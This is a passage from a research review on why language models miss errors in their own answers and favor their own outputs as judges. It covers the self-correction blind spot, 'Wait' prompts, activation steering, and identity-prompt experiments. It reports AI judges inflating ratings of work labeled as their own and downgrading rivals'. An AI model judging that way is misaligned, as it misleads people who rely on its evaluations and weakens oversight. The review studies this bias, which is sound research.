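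*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on self-correction and finds no success in general tasks when the feedback came only from a prompted language model. Self-correction worked where reliable outside feedback was available, after large-scale fine-tuning, or on tasks with unusually suitable properties. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024) disputes the negative conclusion and argues that models can sometimes correct themselves without outside help.

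These results describe models from 2023 and 2024. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) applied the error-finding test of Tyen and colleagues to reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. It concludes that such models can identify and reason about their own errors. But the test uses PaLM 2's solutions, so a good score shows skill at finding errors in general, not necessarily in a model's own answers.

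### Errors that models recognize when asked separately

The clearest early evidence that models can sometimes recognize errors in their own answers comes from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023). The paper introduces three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with at least one false claim. To take an invented example, a model might answer that 97 isn't prime and explain that 97 is 7 × 14. If asked separately whether 7 × 14 is 97, it may well answer no.

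ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes in this way, and GPT-4 identified 87%. Zhang and colleagues say the models "over-commit" to an early mistake, which leads them to make more. The model in the example can do the relevant arithmetic, but it writes a false equation to support the answer it has already given.

Identifying 87% of false claims is impressive only if the model also accepts true ones, because a model that rejected every claim would identify 100%. The separate question also changes more than who appears to have written the claim. It removes the earlier wrong answer and asks the model to check one small claim, which is easier than noticing a problem in the middle of an explanation. A better test of bias would leave the error unchanged and vary only who appears to have made it.

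### The same error in either turn

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same error either in the assistant turn, where the model could continue from it, or in the user turn, after the question. In the simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals and the inserted answer is 3. The model ended its reply without correcting the error when it was in the assistant turn, but explained that the answer is 2 when the error was in the user turn.

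The main experiment used 14 open models that weren't reasoning models, or had their reasoning mode switched off. There were three sets of errors:

- SCLI5 (short for "Self-Correct Like I am 5") has 286 trivial errors in tasks such as adding one or naming the next letter.
- GSM8K-SC has 1,313 school maths solutions with a mistake that GPT-4.1 introduced on request.
- PRM800K-SC has 448 solutions to harder maths problems that contain errors language models really made, though not necessarily the model under test.

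Tsui called the gap between the two conditions the self-correction blind spot:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the assistant turn})}{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the user turn})}$$

Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer on 1.9% of the GSM8K-SC problems when the error was in its own turn and on 65.2% when it was in the user's. Its blind spot is therefore 1 − 0.019/0.652 ≈ 97.1%. The score would be zero if the model did equally well in both conditions, and negative if it did better with the error in its own turn.

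The average blind spot over the 14 models and three sets was 64.5%. The table shows average accuracy in each condition and the blind spot calculated from those averages. The last column gives the results when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the assistant turn.

| Errors | Assistant turn | User turn | Blind spot | Assistant turn plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 49.9% | 91.0% | 45% | 95.7% |
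| GSM8K-SC | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 20.0% | 62.0% | 68% | 50.4% |

The blind spot also appeared outside mathematics, averaging 62.8% across four of the models on logic puzzles and shuffled-object tasks. The errors in those tests came from PaLM 2 solutions that Tyen and colleagues had collected. Tsui could test few closed models because most companies don't let outsiders write text into the assistant turn. The blind spot averaged 52.5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

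Tsui describes the blind spot as consistent across model families and sizes, but results vary widely between models. When the trivial errors were in the model's own turn, Llama 4 Scout reached the right answer 97.6% of the time and Qwen3 14B 0.4% of the time.

Because the measure is a ratio, it can also make a small difference look large. On PRM800K-SC, Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.0% in one condition and 18.1% in the other, a gap of 16 points and a blind spot of 89%. On GSM8K-SC, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 65.5% and 97.4%, a gap of 32 points but a blind spot of 33%. The ratio shows what share of its demonstrated ability a model fails to use, but is less useful for predicting how many errors a system will leave uncorrected.

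### A final answer is not a truth judgment

The benchmark scores whether the model reaches the right final answer. It doesn't ask the model whether the inserted answer is true, or collect a P(True) or stated confidence. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares the final answer with the key. Gemini is also instructed to check whether the model admitted the mistake, which would be closer to a truth judgment, but the blind spot score doesn't use this.

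A model can therefore fail the test even when it gives the wrong answer a very low probability of being true. After "The answer is 3" in the assistant turn, the reply looks finished, and replies in training data usually stop there. When the same error is in the user turn, the model has to write a new reply, and it can work out 1 + 1 from scratch without examining the user's answer.

Tsui acknowledges part of this problem. The experiment can't vary who appears to have written the error separately from where the turn ends, so Tsui makes claims about conversational role, not authorship. One way to separate the two factors would be to leave the error in the assistant turn and add a user message asking whether the answer is correct. This truth query would give the model a new turn while the error still appears to be its own.

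Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured something close to this and found a gap of only 13 points for Llama 3.1 8B's P(True). Their questions were different, but that gap seems too small to explain an almost total failure to correct school maths. Much of the blind spot probably comes from the model not checking its answer at all, rather than checking it and rating it too high.

### Errors the models made themselves

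Inserted errors are useful for testing because a model often has the knowledge to correct them. But many are errors the model would not have made itself, so they make the blind spot look larger than it would be in ordinary use.

Tsui therefore also collected errors that three small models had made themselves, from two existing benchmarks, and showed them in the user turn. There is no blind spot to calculate here. The models had left these errors uncorrected, so their accuracy in the assistant turn is zero by definition. The only informative figure is how many of the errors they corrected once a user appeared to have made them:

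| Model | Source of errors | Number of errors | Corrected in the user turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | ProcessBench (maths) | 198 | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ProcessBench (maths) | 172 | 6.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ProcessBench (maths) | 274 | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | RewardBench 2 (facts) | 76 | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench 2 (facts) | 130 | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench 2 (maths) | 138 | 4.3% |

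On ProcessBench, the models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of their own errors, whereas Qwen2.5 7B reached the right answer on 89.5% of the GSM8K-SC problems when the error was in the user turn. Part of the gap is due to difficulty, since ProcessBench includes olympiad problems, but leaving those out raised the three ProcessBench figures to only 10.5%, 12.5% and 12.4%.

Changing the apparent author of an answer therefore fixed few of these models' real mistakes. The simplest explanation is that the models didn't know the right answers. A model that wrongly answers Monroe instead of Jefferson will usually also accept Monroe when a user proposes it. This is the selection effect described earlier, and it doesn't necessarily apply to GPT-4.1's planted errors.

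But we can't attribute all of the 89% to 96% of errors that stayed uncorrected to ignorance. A model may fail to correct an error in the user turn because it lacks the knowledge, or because the prompt didn't bring that knowledge out. For example, it could repeat the same faulty reasoning but reject one of the steps if asked about that step alone. ChatGPT and GPT-4 rejected most of their own false claims when asked about them separately, though Zhang and colleagues had designed the original questions to provoke this kind of mistake.

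Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. The true share may be slightly lower, because a model that got a question wrong once will sometimes get it right on another attempt, by luck or because the new prompt changes how it approaches the question. To account for this, a researcher would need to ask the question again with no answer attached and subtract that success rate. The samples are also small. The 5.3% for Qwen2.5 7B on factual questions represents four errors, with a margin of plus or minus 5.1 points.

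The two results are compatible but answer different questions. Models often fail to fix an inserted error in their own turn, even when they have the knowledge to fix it. Among the errors that small models really make, at most about one in ten are known to be errors that the model has the knowledge to fix but leaves uncorrected in its own turn. The 64.5% is not an estimate of how many real errors go uncorrected because of bias, as Tsui notes in the paper's limitations.

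### Training data and the word "Wait"

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data that rarely shows anyone correcting their own mistakes. Developers fine-tune chat models on example replies, and the people who write or choose the examples prefer polished answers to ones that go wrong and recover. Tsui counted "correction markers", such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on", in several public training sets. In five ordinary sets, the median reply contained none, and the 95th percentile was only one. In two sets of solutions written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

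The models' behavior fits this account. On GSM8K-SC, they produced 179.5% more correction markers, such as "But" and "However", when the error was in the user turn than when it was in their own. Counting these words is a crude measure, though, because they have many other uses.

The fine-tuning experiment is stronger evidence. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 solutions by reasoning models, fewer than 2% of them about mathematics. Accuracy on GSM8K-SC with the error in the assistant turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, and the average blind spot over the three sets fell by 76.0%. Part of the fall occurred because the blind spot depends on the ratio of this accuracy to accuracy with the error in the user turn, which dropped from 65.2% to 55.6%. If user-turn accuracy had stayed at 65.2%, the GSM8K-SC blind spot would have been 44% instead of 35%, still far below the original 97%.

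This shows that training on error-correction examples can shrink the blind spot. It is weaker evidence that a lack of such examples caused the blind spot, since the training could help even if the cause were something else. The examples also teach a model to write longer replies, which would help if the main problem is that it stops too soon, though Tsui attributes a large share of the improvement to the error-correction content itself.

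Reasoning models had small blind spots, and some were negative. Two models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned from Llama on 600,000 reasoning solutions had blind spots 84.1% smaller on average than those of the Llama models Tsui used for comparison. The larger of the two DeepSeek models did slightly better on both sets of maths problems when the error was in its own turn. So the 64.5% figure applies to ordinary chat models, and there is little reason to expect a similar one for the reasoning models that many developers now use.

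Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The word adds no information about arithmetic, so the improvement can't come from new knowledge. However, it prevents the reply from ending and hints that something is wrong. Either effect could be enough to make a model check its answer.

The hint could also do harm. Every answer in the benchmark is wrong, so a model that always abandoned its answer after "Wait" would often do better. In real use, most of a good model's answers are right, and Huang and colleagues found that a model can lose many right answers when a prompt asks it to reconsider. Before adding "Wait" to every reply, a developer would need to measure how often it makes a correct answer wrong.

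### A direction in the network's activations

Tsui also looked for the blind spot inside two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. As a network processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations, which change from layer to layer. Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of each error, once with the error in the assistant turn and once with it in the user turn, and averaged the difference:

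$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{(i)}_{\text{assistant}} - h^{(i)}_{\text{user}}\right)$$

Here $h^{(i)}$ is the list of activations for error $i$, and $d$ is what Tsui calls the conversational-role direction. Subtracting a multiple of $d$ from the activations should make the rest of the network process an error in the assistant turn more like an error in the user turn. Tsui computed $d$ on GSM8K-SC and subtracted it at layer 13, without changing the text.

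Accuracy on GSM8K-SC rose as the multiple increased. With a multiple of 3, Llama's accuracy rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, while subtracting a random direction of the same length left it at 1.9%. With a multiple of 5, it reached 31.4%, which closed a little under half of the gap to its user-turn accuracy of 65.2%. Qwen's accuracy rose from 19.0% to 60.8% with the same multiple. On PRM800K-SC, a multiple of 3 raised Llama's accuracy from 2.0% to 13.4%.

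The intervention becomes unreliable at high strengths. As the strength increased, Llama's accuracy on the trivial errors rose from 13.6% to 48.6% and then dropped to 27.3%. Llama also occasionally began a new assistant turn before correcting the error, as if its own words were a user's message. For Qwen, a random direction worked about as well as the real one on the trivial errors.

These results make it hard to attribute the blind spot merely to how a researcher arranges the prompt, since the prompt stays the same throughout. But they don't show that the network represents an answer as truer when it appears in the model's own turn, because the direction could equally encode whether a reply is complete or whether the next step is to respond to someone.

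Adding "Wait" was very effective at getting both models to correct themselves, but it hardly moved the activations along this direction. The average shift was equivalent to a multiple of 0.09 for Llama and 0.01 for Qwen. There must therefore be at least two ways to make a model correct itself, and only one of them involves changing whether the error seems to be in the user's turn or the model's.

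### Reviewing in a fresh session

If the conversation discourages a model from finding errors, a developer could copy the answer into a new session and ask for a review there. Song (2026) tested this in *Cross-Context Review* with Claude Opus 4.6. The model wrote 30 items in Korean (10 Python functions, 10 technical documents and 10 presentation scripts), and five errors were planted in each. The model then reviewed each item three times under each of four conditions.

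Song scored the reviews by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported problems that were planted errors) and recall (the share of planted errors that the review found). F1 is low if either precision or recall is low.

| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The item only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, once | Everything | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
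| Fresh session with the original request | The item and the request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | Everything, including the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Review in a fresh session was reliably better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), but not reliably better than a single review in the same session (p = 0.26). The fresh session and the single review both found an average of 1.4 of the five errors, and the fresh session reported fewer problems that weren't there. This is very weak support for the idea that models miss errors because they can see that the work is their own.

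An earlier version of the paper claimed an advantage over all three alternatives. Song withdrew the broader claim after finding that, for one run of the single same-session review, 92% of the problem descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song excluded that run because he could not confirm that the descriptions were unedited model output. The saved records for the other runs don't include raw output either.

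Even the remaining comparison is confounded by language. The same-session reviews were in Korean and the fresh ones were in English, while the program that matched them to the planted errors used Korean descriptions. The difference in language could have helped or hurt the fresh sessions. The experiment also has the same limitation as Tsui's main test, because the errors were planted.

### A spectral theory of the blind spot

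Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical explanation. They represent the model's state after token $t$ as $h_t$ and ask how a small disturbance spreads from one token to the next. The combined effect over $T$ tokens is a product of matrices of derivatives:

$$F_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}$$

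The spectral radius $\rho$ of this matrix is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If $\rho$ is below 1, applying the matrix repeatedly shrinks a disturbance toward zero. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has a blind spot exactly when $\rho$ is at least 1, because its errors then persist or grow.

The proof assumes that each step has bounded derivatives, that $F_T$ has a single leading eigenvalue, and that each state equals the previous state plus a differentiable correction. The last assumption is a problem for transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer adds corrections from layer to layer while it processes one token, but it doesn't compute the next token's state by adding a correction to the current token's state. Petrova and Vejsiu nevertheless say that the assumption holds for all transformers.

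The theory is also a poor fit for the effect it is meant to explain. Its proof relies on treating an error in the user turn as fixed text and an error in the assistant turn as a disturbance inside the network, but in Tsui's experiment both are fixed text that the researcher inserted.

Petrova and Vejsiu also derive that a marker such as "Wait" triggers correction only if its sensitivity, a measure of how much it disturbs the network's state, exceeds $(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$. But their derivation first shows that the sensitivity must be below this value, then concludes that it must be above it. When $\rho$ is 1 or more, the threshold is zero or negative, so any marker would exceed it. They call the threshold "vacuous" in that range, which is where their theory predicts blind spots. To explain why "Wait" works, they use $\rho = 0.95$, where their theory predicts no blind spot.

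The paper reports tests on four text models and several image and video generators. The two text models with an estimated $\rho$ above 1 had blind spots of 64.2% and 61.5%, and the two with $\rho$ below 1 had 9.8% and 7.4%. However, the first two are ordinary chat models and the other two had reinforcement-learning training, so any other difference between the two groups would separate them as well as $\rho$ does.

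Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The four text models' blind spots average about 36%, but the paper's main results, supposedly for the same four models, give 64.5% without intervention and 6.9% with "Wait". The first figure matches Tsui's average for 14 other models, and the second is what remains of that average after an 89.3% reduction. Until someone repeats the measurements independently, the theory adds no reliable evidence about why models miss their own errors.

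## What makes a model treat an answer as its own?

A model keeps no record of which texts it has generated, so it can rate an answer higher for being its own only if something in the prompt indicates whose answer it is.

Four things might make a model treat an answer as its own: the answer's position in the assistant turn, a label that attributes the answer to the model, the model's recognition of its own writing, and familiarity, meaning that the model assigns the text a high probability.

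In ordinary use the four cues occur together, because an answer in the assistant turn is usually one that the model wrote and finds probable. Researchers can separate them by changing one thing about the answer and checking whether the rating falls. The table shows what should happen if a model relied on a single cue. A sibling model here is one from the same family or trained on much of the same data, and its answer replaces the original in the same position and with the same label.

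| Cue | Answer moved to the user turn | Answer relabeled as another model's | Answer paraphrased | Answer replaced by a sibling's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Rating falls | No change | No change | No change |
| Stated label | No change | Rating falls | No change | No change |
| Recognition | No change | No change | Falls if the new wording hides the author | Falls if the model can tell its siblings apart |
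| Familiarity | Little change | No change | Falls if the new wording is less probable | Little change |

These predictions are approximate. Moving an answer also changes the text in front of it, and Kim and Kang found that the preceding text can make the same words much more or less probable. Recognition and familiarity are especially hard to separate, because a model might recognize its own writing by how probable the words are. Many programs for detecting machine-written text work that way.

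The experiments that moved answers between turns are relevant to the first two columns, as is the one in which Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that a visible answer came from another model. Most of the evidence on the other two columns comes from studies of models as judges.

### Can models recognize their own writing?

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* gave the first evidence that recognition might explain self-preference. The researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 summarize 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSum and CNN/DailyMail. They then showed each model its own summary beside one by another model or a person, both unlabeled. In one prompt they asked the model which summary it had written, and in another they asked which was better.

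GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Llama 2 could tell its summaries apart only from those written by people. When the researchers showed one summary at a time, GPT-4 rarely said it had written any of them, including its own, while the other two models tended to say they had written whatever they were shown. GPT-4's ability may be specific to the task, since it scored below 50% on ten-sentence fables in an earlier test that the researchers cite.

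All three models preferred their own summaries. The researchers had no human ratings to compare with, so they argued indirectly. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summary to GPT-3.5's with probability 0.7, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own to GPT-4's with probability 0.6. These probabilities add up to 1.3, but they would add up to 1 if the two judges agreed about quality. The real figures for each pair of models also added up to more than 1, so for some articles both models must have preferred their own work. That could be favoritism, or the models could have different tastes and write to suit them. The outcome-matched control later removed GPT-4's apparent favoritism on XSum, though that result is weak evidence.

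The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summary from a pair, training on 500 articles and testing on the other 500. Both models reached more than 90% accuracy. The better a model became at recognizing its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. It also held when the training articles came from one collection and the test articles from the other.

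The linear relationship doesn't show whether recognition causes preference or the reverse. A model might identify whichever summary is better as its own. To test whether quality was the cause, the researchers had models compare summaries by the fine-tuned models with summaries by the originals. The fine-tuned models' summaries won slightly less often, with an average preference of 0.46, so better writing can't explain why those models preferred their own summaries more strongly.

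They also trained models on unrelated tasks: picking the longer summary, the one with more vowels, or the more readable one, always answering "1", and answering at random. These models fell on the same line as the others, so the relationship is unlikely to be a side effect of training on authorship. But we would expect the same result if some third property, such as length, affected both answers. The researchers acknowledge that their controls can't settle the question, partly because a model might use length to recognize its own text.

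The controls don't exclude another explanation. The recognition and quality questions present the same pair of summaries and call for a reply of "1" or "2". Training a model to answer the recognition question with the number of its own summary may also make it answer the quality question with that number. The model would then show a stronger preference for its own summaries without using authorship as a reason.

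The researchers suggest a cleaner test, paraphrasing a model's text until the model no longer recognizes it and then measuring whether the preference goes away. The third column of the table covers this test.

### Familiar text

A model could also prefer its own writing without recognizing it, if it prefers text that it finds probable. The usual measure of this is perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

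Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to the $i$-th of $n$ tokens, given the prompt and the tokens before it. If a three-token reply has probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4, as if the model chose among four equally likely tokens at each step. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 give a perplexity of 10. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity because the model generates text by choosing tokens to which it gives high probability.

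*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* tested this explanation on Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people voted between two models' replies. The researchers first measured how much eight judges favored themselves. Each judge's score was the rate at which it agreed with the human voter when the human preferred its reply, minus the rate when the human preferred the rival's. GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.520, because it agreed 94.5% of the time when the human preferred its reply and 42.5% of the time when the human preferred the rival's. Three judges had negative scores.

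A fair judge can also score high on this measure. Suppose GPT-4's reply is better in 95% of cases, and that the human voter and a fair judge each pick the better reply 90% of the time, making their mistakes independently. When the human prefers GPT-4's reply, the judge agrees about 90% of the time. When the human prefers the rival's reply, the human is usually mistaken, so the judge agrees only 36% of the time. The fair judge's score is 0.54, slightly above GPT-4's actual score of 0.520. In this example the human votes for GPT-4's reply 86% of the time, close to the 88% in the real data. GPT-4's score is therefore poor evidence that it was biased.

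The perplexity analysis is more useful. For six open models acting as judges, the researchers sorted pairs of replies by difference in perplexity and counted how often each judge chose a given reply. Four of the judges responded to perplexity more strongly than the human voters did. When differences in perplexity were similar, four of the six judges chose their own replies about as often as other models' replies. For these judges, familiarity seems to explain the preference, and the researchers detected no additional effect of authorship.

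The two exceptions were Dolly and StableLM, both early chat models. The researchers also couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so they couldn't test the explanation on the judge with the highest bias score. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models responded to perplexity more than people did, but the collection had no replies from those models, so we can't infer from this how they treated their own replies.

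The researchers read cases in which GPT-4 and the human voter disagreed, and found that the disagreement was often about style. In one case, the models were asked to list blue items. GPT-4 explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings and then gave a list, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. The human voter preferred GPT-3.5's reply, and GPT-4 preferred its own. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 was favoring replies that follow the policies it had learned. That would be familiarity in a broad sense, but a perplexity score might not capture it.

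Preferring familiar answers to factual questions can be reasonable. A model may find "Thomas Jefferson" probable because its training texts agree that he was the third president, which is also a good reason to rate the answer true. Familiarity makes a model overrate an answer's truth only when the text is probable for an irrelevant reason, such as its wording, or when the model has learned a false answer. Some large judges showed this kind of preference in the outcome-matched control.

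Chae and colleagues argue that familiarity can't explain much in their story-constraint experiment. Each model's selections were distinctive enough that a simple classifier could identify which of the ten models had made a given selection 51% of the time, against 10% by chance. If judges preferred what was familiar, they should have favored their own selections even without labels, but they didn't. However, the researchers didn't measure perplexity. Every constraint was a sentence from a fixed list, shown in random order, so a judge's own selection may not have been much more probable to it than the others.

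### Rewriting replies and sharing training data

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that measured harmful self-preference, ran something close to the paraphrase test in *Beyond the Surface*. They had pairs of models answer the same requests and judge the results. To account for quality, they treated the majority vote of three gold judges (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) as the correct verdict. The bias score is the share of comparisons in which a judge picked its own reply, minus the share in which the gold judges picked that reply. Human annotators agreed with the gold judges on 74 of 100 test comparisons.

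On 500 everyday requests from AlpacaEval, small models had much higher bias scores than large ones. Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters scored 41.7 points against Llama 3.1 70B, and the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1. The researchers conclude that larger models are less biased, but this seems to contradict the outcome-matched control, where the excess mostly grew with size.

Random judging could explain the difference. In the comparisons that people checked, the gold judges preferred Llama 3.1 8B's reply to the 70B version's 34% of the time. If both models judged at random, each would pick its own reply half the time, so the 8B model's bias score would be 16 points and the 70B model's −16. This score therefore can't show how favoritism changes with size.

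Next, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both replies in an "attractive" or a "humorous" style, and removed DeepSeek-V3 from the gold judges. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 200,000 conversations so that the models would write more alike. The table shows some of the bias scores, in percentage points.

| Change | Judge | Before | After |
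|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive style | Llama 3.1 70B (base) | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Attractive style | Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Humorous style | Qwen2.5-72B | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Humorous style | Qwen2.5-7B | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Shared training data | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.5 | 2.1 |
| Shared training data | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1 | 1.1 |

The paper's text attributes the scores of 10.5 and 2.1 in the "before" column to the instruction-tuned versions of the models, but it also gives those versions scores of 6.1 and 7.6. The 10.5 and 2.1 presumably belong to the base models, since the researchers fine-tuned those.

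Every score fell, as both recognition and familiarity predict. Position and labels didn't change, so they can't explain the drop. Some bias remained, which suggests that judges also respond to a reply's content, or that a rewritten reply keeps some of its original wording.

The scores could also have fallen because the two replies became closer in quality. If DeepSeek improved the weaker reply while rewriting it, the gold judges would split more evenly, and a judge that guessed would get a lower bias score. To check that rewriting kept the meaning, the researchers plotted numerical representations of the texts before and after, which largely overlapped. This is a reasonable check that the topic stayed the same, but it wouldn't detect a corrected error. Training two models on the same data may also have made their replies more equal in quality.

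Reasoning models showed the same bias. Chen and colleagues had three models built on Qwen2.5-32B judge their own replies against Llama 3.1 70B's. The ordinary chat version picked its own reply 2.6 percentage points more often than the gold judges did. The gap was 4.8 points for a version that DeepSeek had trained to reason and 0.6 points for QwQ-32B, another reasoning model. On 500 requests, these gaps amount to 13, 24 and 3 replies, so the order of the three models means little. QwQ's gap also had little room to grow, because the gold judges already preferred its replies 92.4% of the time.

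The researchers also examined attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Llama 3.1 8B and its instruction-tuned version each gave more attention to its own replies than the other model did. This could contribute to self-preference, but a model can give a reply more attention without judging it more favorably, and the researchers didn't test whether changing the attention would change the verdicts.

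They tested style, training data and reasoning only on AlpacaEval, where judges choose the more helpful reply. They also measured bias on TruthfulQA, where it again tended to be smaller in large models, but the gold judges decided which answers were truthful. So we don't know whether paraphrasing an answer would lower its P(True).

If familiarity leads a model to rate its own answers higher, it should also raise the model's ratings of answers from closely related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence of this in models that process images as well as text. Twelve such models captioned 4,500 images and scored one another's captions. After the researchers adjusted for how strictly each model scored and how good its captions were, all twelve favored their own. Some models in the LLaVA family also favored one another's captions,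 possibly because they share components and training data. Position or label effects alone wouldn't predict this preference within a family. A model that recognized its own writing perfectly wouldn't show it either, unless it also favored related models.

### Telling a judge whose work it is

The label experiment by Chae and colleagues is the cleanest test of the second column. Ten judge models first scored selections without labels. For each judge, the researchers then matched 40 pairs of selections that it had scored almost equally, one its own and one by another model. The judge scored every selection again under both labels, "your own selection" and "another language model", so half the labels were false.

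Averaged over the four scoring criteria, selections labeled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher than those labeled as another model's. Selections labeled as the judge's own averaged 4.92 when the label was true and 4.91 when it was false. Those labeled as another model's averaged 4.48 when the label was true and 4.50 when it was false.

The scores without labels provide a neutral baseline, which the comparison of turns lacked. Across the ten judges, the "own" label raised scores by an average of 0.15 from that baseline, and the "other" label lowered them by 0.28. About two thirds of the gap came from marking down work attributed to someone else. The effects varied by judge. Claude Opus 4.7 raised scores for selections labeled as its own by 0.28 and hardly changed the others, while GPT-5.5 lowered the others by 0.34 and hardly changed those labeled as its own. Llama 4 Maverick lowered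 its scores under both labels, but it was also one of the two judges that gave nearly everything the same score.

To check whether this happened only with story constraints, the researchers had the same models write 90 research proposals, which another model rewrote in a uniform style. The judges scored them on ten-point scales. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. Expected effectiveness rose by 0.05, which was not statistically significant.

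The fall in feasibility scores is hard to explain by a general preference for one's own work. Feasibility and effectiveness are predictions about whether a project would succeed, so they are closer to truth judgments than excitement is. The label slightly lowered feasibility scores and had no clear effect on effectiveness scores. Nobody carried out the proposals, so we can't tell which scores were more accurate. Chae and colleagues note that they didn't test tasks with verifiable answers.

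*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* reports an earlier label test with mixed results. The researchers named the source of each summary, sometimes swapping the names. On XSum, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each preferred whichever summary carried its name. The swap made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail, or for Llama 2 on either dataset. Because the labels were real model names, a judge could have been responding to a name's reputation. The labels "your own selection" and "another language model" avoid that problem.

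### Giving a model a different identity

Experimenters can label whose work a text is, and they can also tell a model in the prompt who it is. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) used such prompts in 72 experiments on eight models, with about 41,000 queries. Most of the experiments used a word-association task, in which a model received a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, such as "wonderful" and "terrible", and had to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, beside each word.

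In the public chat interfaces, models overwhelmingly matched their own names with pleasant words and their rivals' names with unpleasant ones. GPT-4o did so for 98% of the words when the rival was Gemini, where 50% would mean no preference. When the researchers repeated the test through OpenAI's API, the figure was 53%, indistinguishable from chance.

They traced the difference to the system prompt, a block of instructions that a developer puts before the conversation. In the chat interface, this prompt apparently identifies the model as ChatGPT. Without that information, GPT-4o didn't reliably identify itself. When asked which version of Claude it was, it readily answered Claude 2.0.

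The researchers could therefore assign identities, both true and false. The table shows how often each model gave its own real name the favorable words, and its rival's the unfavorable ones:

| Model and rival | Told its true identity | Told it was the rival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, against Gemini | 94% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o, against Claude | 91% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against GPT | 99% | 56% |
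| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against Claude | 90% | 12% |

Three of the four preferences reversed, and the fourth fell to about chance. The preference followed the assigned identity rather than the true one, even when the assigned identity was a fictional model called Kingo. Style recognition can't explain this, because the models weren't judging anything they had written.

Lehr and colleagues considered whether merely seeing a name in the prompt might make a model favor it. The instruction "You are not ChatGPT" didn't make models favor ChatGPT, and it often strengthened their preference for the other model. They also considered role-playing, in which a model told that it is ChatGPT acts as it expects ChatGPT to act. When they added an instruction to be neutral and unbiased, GPT-4o's preference weakened slightly and Gemini's didn't change. They take this as evidence against role-playing, but it is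 not strong evidence, because a model playing the part of ChatGPT can still fail to be neutral despite the instruction.

With no identity assigned, models still paired words such as "me" and "myself" with the pleasant list, and phrases such as "not me" and "them" with the unpleasant one. This suggests that models already associate "me" with pleasantness, and that the system prompt only supplies a name. The pattern could also arise partly because "not me" contains a negation.

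A model's assigned identity also affected some practical ratings. In three invented scenarios, the researchers asked models to evaluate a job applicant who praised one model and dismissed another, a security product built on one of the models, and the safety of a medical chatbot. In 20 of 24 comparisons, the models gave significantly higher ratings to the option associated with their assigned identity. Under the ChatGPT identity, GPT-4o rated a chatbot running on GPT 4.77 for safety and one running on Gemini 4.61, on a seven-point scale. With a prompt that identified it as Gemini, it rated them 4.57 and 5.11, respectively.

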